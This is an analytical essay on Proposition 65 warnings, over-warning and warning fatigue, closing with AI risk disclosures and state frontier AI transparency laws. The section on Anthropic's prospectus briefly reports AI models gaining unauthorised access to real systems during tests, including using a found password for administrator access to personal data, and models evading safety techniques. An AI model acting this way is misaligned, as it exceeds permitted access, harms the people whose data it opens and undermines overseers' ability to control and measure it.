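The duty to warn covers many kinds of business. A shoe company in Michigan may have to warn its Californian customers, a dentist may have to warn patients about the materials in a filling, and a factory may have to warn people who live next to it. A business violates the law only if it knows it is exposing people to the chemical, but it does not have to know that a warning was required. The duty applies only when people are exposed to a chemical, so an airline does not have to warn passengers about lead inside the baggage compartment, which they will never touch.

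Under *Health and Safety Code section 25249.11*, as published by Public.Law, Proposition 65 exempts businesses with fewer than 10 employees, all government bodies and public water systems. Regulations reprinted by the California Department of Industrial Relations count each part-time worker as one employee. A shop with two full-time and eight half-time workers therefore has to give warnings, whereas the TRI would count them as six full-time employees and exempt the shop.

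### How much exposure requires a warning?

The list is based on hazard, but the duty to warn depends on the amount of exposure. A business does not have to warn about exposures below a safe level, which the law defines differently for cancer and for reproductive harm.

For a carcinogen, the safe level is the daily dose that would cause no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed to it throughout a 70-year lifetime, as OEHHA's predecessor agency (1989) put it in a document on the dye chemical benzidine. To calculate the dose, toxicologists need the chemical's potency, which is the extra lifetime risk of cancer from taking in one milligram per kilogram of body weight every day. Suppose the potency is 0.02 and the person weighs 70 kilograms:

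Safe level = (accepted risk × body weight) ÷ potency = (0.00001 × 70) ÷ 0.02 = 0.035 milligrams, or 35 micrograms, a day.

If a snack contains 10 micrograms of this chemical per serving, someone could eat three servings a day and stay below the limit, but a fourth would exceed it. More potent chemicals have much lower limits. The predecessor agency proposed a limit of 0.001 micrograms a day for benzidine, 35,000 times lower than the limit in this example.

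One case in 100,000 is a small risk for each person. If all of California's roughly 39 million people took in the limit every day for 70 years, the formula would predict at most 390 extra cancers, or between five and six a year. The calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, which is difficult to test.

For reproductive harm, the safe level is one-thousandth of a dose that has no observable effect. Justia's *Section 25805*, which reproduces the state's limits, lists 140 micrograms a day for acrylamide, so the state accepts that 140 milligrams a day would have no observable effect. For BPA absorbed through the skin, the limit is 3 micrograms a day. A product that delivers 4 micrograms a day needs a warning, even though 3,000 micrograms would do no observable harm by the state's own figures. This margin is cautious, but it means a product can carry a warning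 about reproductive harm when its dose is hundreds of times lower than any that has had an effect.

In a lawsuit, the business has to prove that the exposure was below the safe level (FindLaw, *California Code, Health and Safety Code*). This is easier when OEHHA has published a limit for the chemical. Otherwise each side brings its own evidence about what the limit should be. A business can also ask OEHHA for a "safe use determination", a finding that its product needs no warning. Either route costs more than printing a label, which is one reason businesses warn when they may not need to.

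The standard warnings don't mention the dose. A product slightly over the limit and one that exceeds it a thousandfold can carry identical words.

### Private enforcement

The Attorney General, other public prosecutors and private plaintiffs can sue a business that fails to warn. A private plaintiff must first give 60 days' notice to the business and the prosecutors, who can take over the case. The plaintiff must also send the Attorney General a certificate of merit, with expert evidence of the violation. Polsky recalls that plaintiffs usually dropped a planned suit when the Attorney General's office told them it had no merit.

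The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation per day, and each sale of a product may count as a violation. A company that sold 1,000 jars of a spice without a required warning could in theory owe $2.5 million, although courts can impose much less. The private plaintiff keeps 25 per cent of the penalty and can also recover legal fees, whereas under EPCRA the whole penalty would go to the US Treasury. Some lawyers and plaintiffs therefore specialise in Proposition 65 cases, and critics call them bounty hunters.

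Most cases end in a settlement. The California Attorney General's *2018 Summary of Settlements* records 829 settlements worth $35.2 million, an average of about $42,000. Lawyers' fees and costs accounted for $27.3 million of this, or 77.5 per cent, civil penalties for $6.0 million, and other payments for the remaining $1.9 million. The annual summaries in the Attorney General's *Annual Settlement Reports* stop at 2019.

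These figures support the complaint that much of the money goes to lawyers. But they leave out what companies agreed to change, which may matter more than the payments, and the Attorney General cautions against judging the settlements by the totals alone. Polsky credits private suits with reducing diesel fumes in school buses and lead in drinking taps, and argues that public agencies have too few staff to do this work. The law has also given public prosecutors a way to act where federal rules were weak. California used Proposition 65 to sue the manufacturer of Brazilian Blowout, a hair-straightening treatment that exposed salon workers to formaldehyde. Polsky says the case helped prompt the first congressional oversight hearing on cosmetic safety in 30 years.

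Enforcement has probably increased since 2018. *CA Proposition 65 Settlements/Judgements Summary Q1 2026* (2026), by the testing company Bureau Veritas, counted 215 settlements and judgments over metals in the first three months of 2026. These were half of all cases, which implies a total of about 430 for the quarter. Lead alone accounted for 171, perhaps partly because it is easy to find. Polsky notes that enforcers concentrate on the few chemicals that are easiest to test for, so dangerous chemicals that are harder to test for may get little attention.

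Settlements in the Attorney General's own cases can be small. Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the food company Jayone settled a case over cadmium and lead in nine seafood products for $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees.

### The short-form warning

For most of Proposition 65's history, a business could satisfy the law with a warning that named no chemical. Regulators agreed on generic wording with industry in 1988, and any business that used it was protected from lawsuits over the content of its warning. Rules adopted in 2016 replaced that wording with a longer text that names at least one chemical for each type of harm. The warning on a can of paint might read that it "can expose you to chemicals including toluene", which California lists as a cause of birth defects or other reproductive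 harm.

Businesses objected that this would not fit on small packages, so OEHHA also allowed a short form with a warning symbol, the word "WARNING", the type of harm (such as "Cancer") and the address of a state website. It did not have to name a chemical. Businesses could use it on products of any size, and it soon appeared on refrigerators, stoves and washing machines.

OEHHA's *Proposition 65 Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) reports that the agency wrote to 40 businesses about their warnings between 2019 and 2023, 33 of which used the short form. Most did not identify any exposure that was likely to need a warning. OEHHA did not choose the businesses at random, so the letters can't show how common the problem was. The agency also tallied 440 inquiries from the public in April 2023. Of the consumers who wrote, 79 per cent wanted more information about a specific product, and in two-thirds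 of those cases the warning had not named a chemical. One person had bought an electric kettle with a cancer warning and could not find out what the warning was about.

A rule that took effect on 1 January 2025 requires short-form warnings to name at least one chemical for each type of harm, for example "Cancer risk from exposure to formaldehyde". OEHHA first proposed a change in January 2021 but missed the deadline to complete it and had to start again. Businesses can keep using the old version until 1 January 2028, and anything they make and label before then can stay on sale with the old warning.

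A business that has to name a chemical in its warning must first find out whether its product contains a listed one, and OEHHA expects some businesses to discover they don't need a warning. Shoppers will also be able to look up the chemical. But the warning on a product with five listed carcinogens has to name only one of them, and it still won't give the dose.

### Do companies change their products?

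A company can avoid the warning by removing the chemical or reducing exposure to below the safe level. Polsky argues that prompting these changes is the law's real purpose and that it has made thousands of products safer, usually without the public noticing. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* repeats several examples from the state's website. Manufacturers removed the solvent trichloroethylene from most correction fluids and toluene from most nail polishes, and reduced the lead in ceramic glazes.

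Such examples don't show how often companies reformulate. Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues at the Silent Spring Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley, conducted 32 semi-structured interviews with business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers in more than a dozen sectors. The institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78 per cent of interviewees said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among manufacturers, 81 per cent used the list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63 per cent said the law also led them to reformulate products sold outside California. Companies were very reluctant to put the word "cancer" on a product and wanted to avoid lawsuits.

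The interviews are good evidence of how the law influences companies, because managers know why they changed an ingredient and those in several sectors gave the same explanation. But they are poor evidence of how much has changed. Seventy-eight per cent of 32 is 25 people, and they came from large companies, including leading "green" cleaning brands, that may care more about toxic ingredients than a typical business does. Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They're Quietly Dropping Them* says the companies were anonymous, so they had less reason to boast, but outsiders can't check their answers. The interviews also didn't measure how many products the companies had altered or whether the new ingredients were safer.

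### Chemical levels in people's bodies

*Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) looked for the law's effects in blood and urine data from a national health survey that tests about 5,000 people a year. It covered 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016. California added only 11 of these to the Proposition 65 list during that period, so only those 11 had measurements from before and after listing.

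For each of the 11 chemicals, the researchers compared the change in levels among Californians with the change among other Americans (a difference-in-differences design), adjusting for age, sex, income and ethnicity. A larger fall in California would suggest a local effect, such as Californians reading the warnings and avoiding the products.

They found no such effect. Levels of six of the 11 chemicals fell significantly after listing, but they fell by similar amounts in California and elsewhere. BPA levels, for example, were about a third lower after 2013 than before among Californians, and about 40 per cent lower among other Americans. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

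One explanation is that companies reformulated their products for the whole country, as many interviewees said. In that case, the other states are a poor comparison group, because the law also changed what their residents bought. Another is that the law had little effect and levels fell everywhere for other reasons. Comparing California with the other states can't show which explanation is right.

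The national trend is not enough to show that listing lowered chemical levels, because levels also fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals that California had not listed by the end of the period. After lawsuits, press coverage and pressure from EPA, levels of PFOS, one of the PFAS, fell by 77 per cent before California listed it in 2017. The difference-in-differences model also has no separate term for existing trends, so a chemical whose level had been falling steadily for years would appear to have dropped after its listing.

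The timing also makes it hard to attribute the fall in BPA to the warnings. BPA's first listing was brief and its second came in 2015. Businesses have 12 months after a listing before they must warn, so none had to warn about BPA until 2016, the last year of the data. If the law contributed to the earlier fall, it was because companies were preparing for the warning or because the dispute drew attention to the chemical.

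The evidence that Proposition 65 had an effect is stronger for DEHP, a phthalate used to make plastics flexible. After California listed it in 2003, private and public enforcers brought well-publicised cases, which companies settled by agreeing to reformulate their products. DEHP levels then fell by about a third. But California also directly limited some uses of the chemical, so the decline can't all be credited to the warning law.

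Direct regulation has had a clearer effect. California's rules on diesel engines helped cut diesel emissions there by 78 per cent between 1990 and 2014, and Californians have lower levels of several diesel-related chemicals than other Americans. The comparison with Proposition 65 is not quite fair, because cleaner engines in California mainly clean the air there, whereas a shampoo reformulated because of Proposition 65 may be sold everywhere. But Knox and colleagues, who include Polsky and are sympathetic to the law, conclude that a right-to-know law is not enough by itself to eliminate exposure to the chemicals it covers.

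### Replacing one chemical with another

The same measurements suggest that some companies replaced listed chemicals with close relatives that were not on the list.

| Listed chemical | Level after listing | Close relative | Level of the relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA (2013, again in 2015) | Median fell 15 per cent between 2013–14 and 2015–16 | BPS, not listed at the time | Median rose 20 per cent over the same years |
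| DnBP, a phthalate (2005) | About a third lower | DiBP, not listed | Median rose 240 per cent between 2001–02 and 2015–16 |
| DEHP, a phthalate (2003) | About a third lower | DiNP, listed in 2013 | Median rose until 2011–12, then fell 65 per cent between 2013–14 and 2015–16 |

These pairs are better evidence than the general decline that the law influenced manufacturers. Growing public concern about plastics would tend to reduce both chemicals in a pair, whereas a company trying to avoid a warning has a reason to replace one with the other. Still, the BPS figures cover only two survey periods, and campaigns specifically against BPA could have had the same effect.

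Substitution also makes it hard to tell how much the law has improved health. If the replacement is as harmful as the original chemical, the company avoids the warning but its customers gain little. Proposition 65 does not require replacements to be safer, although Knox and colleagues recommend that it should.

California can list the replacement too, but this takes years. Businesses became liable for penalties over BPS only at the end of 2024, by which time it was common in the coating on shop receipts. BPS accounted for nearly a fifth of all violation notices in 2025, according to LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026), and two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over it. State regulators are now considering listing a whole class of bisphenols, which would make it harder for manufacturers to switch to another.

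## Do too many warnings make people stop paying attention?

Critics of Proposition 65 often complain that businesses put warnings on products that don't need them, and that shoppers have therefore stopped reading them. CalChamber's *Proposed Change to Prop. 65 Warning Rules Will Increase Business Costs* (2021), from the state's main business lobby, calls the warnings "white noise". Over-warning and warning fatigue are separate problems, and either could exist without the other. The evidence for over-warning is good, but the evidence for fatigue is more mixed, and much of it comes from warnings on computer screens instead of product labels.

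### Why businesses over-warn

Suppose putting a warning on a product costs a company $1,000, and settling a claim that it should have warned costs $60,000, including its own lawyers' fees. If the chance of a claim is p, leaving the warning off costs $60,000 × p on average. Warning is cheaper once p exceeds $1,000 ÷ $60,000, or about 1.7 per cent.

The calculation depends on the chance of a lawsuit, not on whether the product is dangerous. A manager who is almost certain that a product is below the safe level will still save money by labelling it if there is a one-in-50 chance of a lawsuit.

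CalChamber argues that proving an exposure was low is so technical and expensive that settling often costs less, even when the claim is frivolous. CalChamber has a stake in the issue, but OEHHA also says that businesses warn to avoid lawsuits over exposures that do not occur. When a customer asked a pet-bed company about its warning label, the office manager said that nothing in the bed could cause cancer, but that the company had to put the warning on everything. Other businesses warn about a chemical sealed inside an appliance's motor.

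CalChamber and OEHHA disagree about whether the new rule on naming a chemical in warnings will help. Suppose that finding out which chemical to name raises the cost of a warning from $1,000 to $5,000. The break-even chance of a claim, above which a warning saves a business money, would rise to 8.3 per cent. Businesses that are unlikely to face a lawsuit would then stop warning, as OEHHA hopes, but those in industries where private enforcers are active would continue, as CalChamber predicts.

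### How much a label tells the reader

Suppose a shop sells 100 products, 10 of which exceed the legal limit for some chemical, and puts warnings on 60 products, including those 10. A product picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, while one with a warning has about a 17 per cent chance. If the shop had put warnings on only 12 products, including the same 10, a product with a warning would have an 83 per cent chance of exceeding the limit.

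In this example, the 40 products without a label are all below the limit, so a cautious shopper could still learn something from a missing label. That is harder in California, which exempts carcinogens that occur naturally in food, such as the aflatoxins in peanuts (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, 2019). A food with no warning may therefore carry a greater cancer risk than one with a warning.

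Their title refers to a village that sounds the same alarm for wolves and for puppies. Puppies also bite, so the alarm is never false, but people soon learn to ignore it. That is reasonable, because the alarm carries little information. A louder alarm or a brighter label might win back people's attention, but they still would not know how serious the danger was.

A warning can also do harm when people obey it. Robinson and colleagues separate readers who would be better off without the product from those who would be better off using it, and ask how many in each group stop. Suppose that 100 people would each gain $50 by giving up a product, while 900 would each lose $5. If 60 per cent of both groups give it up, the gain is $3,000 and the loss is $2,700. If the 400 people who continue each suffer $1 worth of worry, the warning does $100 more harm than good.

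In January 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised women who were or might become pregnant to avoid fish high in mercury, such as shark and swordfish, while noting that seafood was an important part of their diet. Shimshack and Ward found in supermarket scanner data that at-risk households then cut back on fish of every kind, and so lost omega-3 fatty acids, which protect the heart and help a child's brain develop. Robinson and colleagues valued the health loss at about $30 per household, and estimated that the same households would have gained $587 by switching to low-mercury fish. These shoppers paid attention to the official warning, but they reacted to the word "mercury" and missed the distinction between species. In 2017 a chart of which fish to eat and how often replaced the advice.

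### What people make of a Proposition 65 warning

The economist Kip Viscusi tested the wording of Proposition 65 in a survey published in 1988, soon after the law took effect. The respondents lived in Illinois, so Viscusi changed the state named in the warning and asked them to imagine the warning on a product such as breakfast cereal. Sixty-nine per cent thought it implied the same risk as the first American cigarette warning, from 1966. On a scale of risk, 21 per cent placed the product between no risk and one can of cola sweetened with saccharin, 44 per cent between the cola and a pack of cigarettes, and 35 per cent between one pack and five.

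Those answers were far too high for most products. Robinson and colleagues estimate that smoking carries more than 10,000 times the cancer risk that triggers a Proposition 65 warning. However, the survey measured how people interpret the wording when a researcher asks them to, in a state where the warnings were not on every shelf. It is good evidence that the wording makes new readers overestimate small risks, but it can't show what people in Los Angeles do when they have already seen the same warning many times.

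People seem to find warnings more helpful when the wording is more specific. The UC Davis Extension Collaboration Center's *Proposition 65 Clear and Reasonable Warning Regulations Study* (2015) surveyed 1,527 people in the waiting rooms of 19 motor vehicle offices in California. When shown two warnings side by side, 66 per cent found the one that named specific chemicals more helpful. Over half said they would be very or somewhat likely to visit the state's website if they wanted more information. The survey did not track what people did when they saw warnings in shops, and their behaviour there may differ from their answers.

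Some Californians do look for more information. OEHHA recorded about 421,000 visitors a month to its warnings website in early 2023, down from 475,000 in 2021. The decline might reflect fatigue or any of the many other things that affect a website's traffic. Some of the visitors were presumably businesses checking the rules. A shop worker wrote to the agency that some customers were numb to the labels, while others wanted to know what the chemical was and got frustrated when nobody could tell them.

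### Experiments on repeated warnings

Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens as a stimulus is repeated. The clearest experiments use computer security warnings, which researchers can show repeatedly while they measure attention. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about 2 seconds after three exposures. Part of that drop may occur because people who have already read a message have less reason to read it again.

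Brain scans suggest that people's loss of attention to repeated warnings is not entirely a choice. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, researchers repeatedly showed people the same warnings in a scanner and found that the brain's response dropped substantially. They acknowledge that the repetitions came close together, whereas people normally see such warnings days or weeks apart. The spacing matters because attention recovers after a break, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023). Attention also recovers when the warning's appearance keeps changing.

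People dismiss many security warnings for reasons other than having seen too many. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which 53 per cent of participants clicked past a warning on a banking site and typed in their passwords. Habituation may have contributed, but so may a failure to understand the warning. Across the research, the paper reports, some investigators blame habituation and others blame misunderstanding. The cause matters because showing a warning less often won't help people who never understood it.

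Habituation can also spread from one message to another. *When information security depends on font size* explains that people may ignore a new warning because it looks like notices they have learned to dismiss. A company that over-warns can therefore weaken other companies' warnings as well as its own.

Repeated warnings do not always make people stop paying attention. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* reports a test on public roads in which people in a self-driving car received four requests to take back control. The researchers found no significant change in how much the drivers watched the road as the requests went on. Individual drivers varied a lot, and the test lasted only one day, so it might have missed a small or gradual decline. But a likely reason for the result is that every request was real and required the driver to act,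 whereas a shopper can ignore a cancer warning on a kettle without noticing any consequence.

Together, the experiments make it very likely that people pay less attention to identical, frequent warnings that call for no action. But we can't tell from them how much more attention Californians would pay to Proposition 65 labels if there were fewer. Measuring that would require comparing shops or districts with different numbers of labels and recording what people bought.

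### The general case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure (requiring one party to give another information for a decision) usually fails, and that bad labels are only part of the problem. For it to work, lawmakers must choose the right facts, the company must present them properly, and the reader must notice them, understand them and use them to decide better. Even if each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, disclosure would work only about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33).

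They also argue that disclosures accumulate. Each law's drafters think about their own notice, but a person who takes out a loan, sees a doctor and installs an app in the same week faces all the notices at once. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they look inexpensive and offend few people, and may then put off a measure that would work better. Robinson and colleagues are more sympathetic to warnings but share the worry about accumulation. They imagine a mother who gives her child a hundred warnings, from looking both ways before crossing the street to staying out of puddles. If the warning about puddles makes the child slightly less attentive to the one about traffic, it does more harm than good. No agency has to account for that lost attention when it requires a new label.

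One reply is that a warning can work even if nobody reads it, because companies change their products to avoid having to carry it. In 2003 the FDA ordered manufacturers to list trans fats, which increase the risk of heart disease, on nutrition labels from 2006. In a cautious forecast, the agency assumed that consumers would cut their intake by 0.1 per cent and that margarine makers would reduce the trans fat in their products by 10 per cent. By 2012 consumption had fallen by about 78 per cent, and researchers later found that companies had changed many recipes. The label was not the only cause, because in the same years cities banned trans fats in restaurants, people sued food companies, and the medical evidence against trans fats grew stronger. Still, shoppers reading labels could hardly have caused such a large drop on their own.

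Competition helps explain why companies respond so strongly. In an example from Robinson and colleagues, a company with no rivals might sell 15 per cent more by making its product safe enough to avoid a warning, but the extra sales may not cover the expense. With rivals, the first company to make the change might gain 40 per cent, and the last one left with a warning might lose 60 per cent. Each company therefore has a reason to change its product, even though once they all do, they have roughly their old market shares and higher costs.

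Supporters of Proposition 65, such as Polsky and Schwarzman in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, make the same argument, and the interviews with business leaders described earlier support it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection would lose much of its force if readers didn't matter, but they matter indirectly, because a company fears a label only if it expects the label to cost it money. Suppose a safer recipe costs $30,000. The company changes the recipe if a cancer warning would lose it $50,000 in sales, but prints the label if shoppers have seen the warning on everything and the loss is only $5,000. Over-warning could therefore weaken the pressure on manufacturers too. It does not seem to have eliminated that pressure, since the managers interviewed still wanted to avoid the word "cancer" after more than 30 years of the law.

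### AI risks in securities filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must already warn investors about their material risks, including any from AI. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The share of companies in the S&P 500 share index that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025.

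In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these warnings with actual events, using 18,229 filings by 328 companies and 9,001 incidents in which an AI system had caused harm. They used an AI model to sort both the warnings and the incidents into 24 types of risk, and checked its labels against a human's. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after, so they could see whether the company had named that type of risk.

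| Did the company name this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not name before the incident or in its next filing. This method of counting is generous to companies, because even a vague sentence about AI errors can count as naming the risk.

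Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of harm but not the second. A plausible explanation is that an injured customer can sue, while damage to a country's press seldom costs the company anything. The same incentive leads a pet-bed maker to issue a warning that names no specific hazard. Because companies write warnings where they expect legal claims, some risks get too many warnings and others get none.

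Companies rarely changed their warnings after an incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1 per cent, led a company to revise its filing to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

Coverage has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become more honest about the dangers of their products, or they may have started listing every AI risk they could think of. Experience with cybersecurity suggests that the second explanation is plausible. Companies that warned about cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so investors could learn something from the warnings. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to warn regardless of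 their exposure, and the link weakened. The AI warnings may still be of some use to investors, because another study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that share prices fall less after an incident if the company had disclosed the risk.

### How Anthropic's prospectus describes catastrophe

The study could not include Anthropic, which was still a private company. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, with a 69,800-word section on risk factors. Meta's had 15,600 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). An investor reading 240 words a minute would need nearly five hours to finish Anthropic's section.

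The best-known sentence in Anthropic's S-1 filing discusses concerns that advanced AI systems, without enough safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges some people "within our organization" share this concern. Anthropic thus reports the concern without committing to a likelihood. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more direct, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

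Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's prospectus is. Mills calls it unusually candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it plays the danger down a good deal, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice and treats misbehaving models as an ordinary business problem. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else. Chakravorti, who runs a register of AI harms, found that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills.

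Some passages are much more informative than the sentence about humanity. Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case the model found a password, used it to get administrator access, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic also warns that its models have got better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions "may decline as a result". Outsiders can ask follow-up questions about a break-in, such as how long staff took to notice it, but most of the headlines were about the general warning of existential risk, which gives them nothing comparable to investigate.

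The length of the section makes such details harder to find. As with a Proposition 65 label, adding a paragraph costs a company very little, while shareholders could sue if it leaves out a risk that later materialises. Robinson and colleagues had already used prospectuses as an example of over-warning in 2019, because a list of a few dozen risks makes it hard to see which are important.

### Chatbot disclaimers and repeated extinction warnings

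Many chatbots display a permanent notice that their answers may contain mistakes. The wording is always the same, the notice appears constantly, and nothing usually happens to people who ignore it. The security experiments associate all of these features with habituation. The notice also carries little information. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers contain a serious error. A notice on all 1,000 would mark a bad answer one time in 50. If the developer could instead flag 60 doubtful answers that included 15 of the bad ones, one flag in four would mark a bad answer. Users would have a better reason to check the flagged answers, but the other five bad answers would have no flag, and people might trust them more than they do now. A developer worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer to put the notice on every answer.

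Warnings of human extinction raise a different problem, because nobody can learn from experience whether they are true. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors hiding in China, usefully distinguishes two kinds of habituation, although it concerns surveillance. Some defectors relaxed because they had learned more about how the authorities might track them and could protect themselves more precisely, which the researchers call adaptive habituation. Others relaxed only because time had passed without harm, which they call erosive habituation.

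Three years without a catastrophe are a reason to worry slightly less about AI, but not to stop worrying. Suppose someone thinks the annual chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The probability of three years without one is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73 per cent, if the higher figure is right, and 99.7 per cent if the lower one is. The person should now give the higher figure a probability of 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.997), or about 42 per cent, down from 50. Those three years are even weaker evidence if the danger comes mainly from more capable models that do not exist yet.

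Robinson and colleagues expect people to stop believing those who continually raise false alarms. They cite the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. The clock had not been set further than 10 minutes from midnight since 1998. Their prediction is reasonable, but they give no data on whether people have stopped paying attention to the clock.

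Events in 2026 suggest that the public was still paying attention to warnings about AI. More than three years after the heads of the leading companies signed their statement on extinction, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the frontier developers of "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, the fears then spread far beyond the industry, and the singer Sheryl Crow joined the discussion. The estimate was no more alarming than Amodei's. The resignation may have made the difference, since giving up a job at Anthropic is a much greater sacrifice for a person than adding a sentence to a prospectus is for the company.

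## What do the frontier AI transparency laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report certain incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties, but more of the information goes to regulators rather than the public. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

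California enacted its law first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) reports. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but the governor did not sign it until December, after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the changes adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

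Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The three laws share "the same core regulatory template" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so they differ mostly in deadlines, penalties and checks.

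### Which companies must comply

New York and Illinois use California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

The RAISE Act's text, as the New York State Senate publishes it, counts the computing power used in later training as well as in the original run. A developer that spent 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the first run and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. But the developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power itself, so a start-up that makes small changes to somebody else's model does not qualify. A company that only hosts a model or builds applications on it does not qualify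 either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm in the earlier example that sells appointment software to hospitals would have no duties under the Act.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

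Companies choose the danger thresholds and safeguards, but the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. For example, if a developer promises to have outsiders test whether every model can help with biological weapons, skipping those tests breaks the law, but a developer can lawfully skip them if it never made that promise.

The second document is the transparency report, which is due by the time a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million is too small for the extra requirements, so its report could leave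 out risk entirely. Developers can put all this information in a system card.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must generally describe and justify what they remove.

New York and California define catastrophic risk in almost the same way, as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition excludes risks from a model repeating instructions already available in a similar form elsewhere, as well as losses from a fall in share prices. If an AI-run cyberattack cost $300 million to repair and reduced the victim's market value by $2 billion, only the $300 million would count towards the threshold.

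### Models that only the developer uses

A developer may use a new model internally for months, for example to write software or run experiments, before selling access to it. New York's law counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger a transparency report. The developer must still explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

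Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. California's summaries go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The public cannot request them. As with the TRI's estimates, the duty depends on work the company has already done, so a company that assesses little has little to report. The framework limits this problem only if it commits the company to regular assessments.

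### Which incidents developers must report

New York's definition of a critical safety incident, which matches California's, has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
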